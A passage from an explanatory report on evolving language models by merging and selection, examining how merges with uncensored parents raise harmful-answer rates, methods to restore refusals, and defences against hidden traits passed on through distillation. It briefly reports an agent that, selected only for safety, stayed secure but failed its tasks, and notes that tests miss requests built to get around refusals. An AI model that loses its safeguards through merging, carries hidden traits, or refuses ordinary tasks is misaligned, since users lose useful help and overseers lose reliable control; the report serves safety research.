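| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 49 | 49 |

The repair did not measurably reduce performance in mathematics, but the test favoured the repair because the uncensored parent was the same kind of model that had supplied the directions. Another parent had lost its refusals through further training, which changed the weights in other directions. Merging it with Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 47%, and the repair reduced it only to 45%. An ordinary instruction-following adapter caused a smaller rise, from 20% to 28%, which the repair also failed to undo.

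Two related methods use a safe model. *SafeMERGE* blends in the safe model's layers only where fine-tuning has moved a layer away from safe behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, it matched their repair method on both harmful answers and retained ability. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found that simply blending a specialist model's task vector with one from safety training made the specialist safer while keeping it useful.

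Restoring safety by further training can reduce reasoning accuracy much more. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests lowered their accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.2 and 14.6 points. Training on another set of safety examples harmed reasoning less but also restored less safety.

The loss may come partly from examples unlike the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the safety examples to match what the model would normally produce. Training on the rewritten examples instead of the originals improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one set of examples and 21.2% for another, while maintaining safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead trains on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can verify, to improve safety without losing general ability.

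### Safety as a second fitness score

A breeder can also select on safety directly. In the earlier example, suppose the score is skill minus half the unwanted trait, and the breeder selects just as strictly as before. The unwanted trait then stays level, and skill rises by 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.4. If $r$ is the correlation between the two traits, holding the unwanted one level multiplies the gain in skill by

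$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

If the correlation between the two traits is 0.5, the breeder keeps 87% of the gain. At 0.9 the breeder keeps 44%, and if the traits always go together, there is no gain.

Choosing how many points of skill a point of safety is worth can be difficult. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a search that avoids this choice by keeping every merge unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. But this rule keeps the most skilled variant, however unsafe it is, unless another matches its skill and is safer. The breeder therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept when picking the final model.

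*Harmony Harness* (2026) applied such a search to the prompts and software around an AI agent, not to its weights. Evolving them for one objective made the agent less safe elsewhere. When the search selected only for safety, the agent was secure on tasks but failed to solve them. When it selected for both objectives, one of the 15 new versions had the best result on both scores. Those scores came from the same tasks the search had used to choose that version, so part of this success could be luck. In another search with 24 new versions, two survived because each was better than the other on one score.

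### Mixed base models and repeated tests

Using several base models reduces subliminal learning, as Tang and colleagues' results show, but it makes breeding much less efficient. Variants with different bases can't share a frozen model or be merged by averaging, so they can pass on skills only through text. The experiments on hidden traits don't measure how much this reduces reasoning performance.

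Hidden traits are easier to find in a population that shares one base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares several models fine-tuned from the same base on different data from one teacher. The hidden trait changes the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the changes from useful skills vary in size. This makes it possible to find and remove the trait without knowing what it is. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a simpler defence, a drift penalty like GRPO's. Such a penalty could also slow the learning of useful skills.

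Testing every generation for unwanted traits takes computation but doesn't itself harm reasoning. GENOME tests each variant's fitness on 200 problems, so adding 400 harmful requests would triple the number of answers needed. The breeder should also compare each generation with the founders. At a rate of 20% harmful answers, a 400-request test has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a 2-point rise in one generation would look like noise, but ten such rises would double the rate to 40%.

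The tests can also miss problems. Ma and colleagues found that a low rate of harmful answers to fixed requests didn't predict how a model would respond to requests designed to get around its refusals. Their two classifiers together agreed with human judgement on 84 of 100 sampled answers. When the breeder rejects variants based on test results, average skill also falls. In the earlier example, discarding the half of the population with the most of the unwanted trait would lower average skill by 0.4 standard deviations, as much as one round of selection adds.
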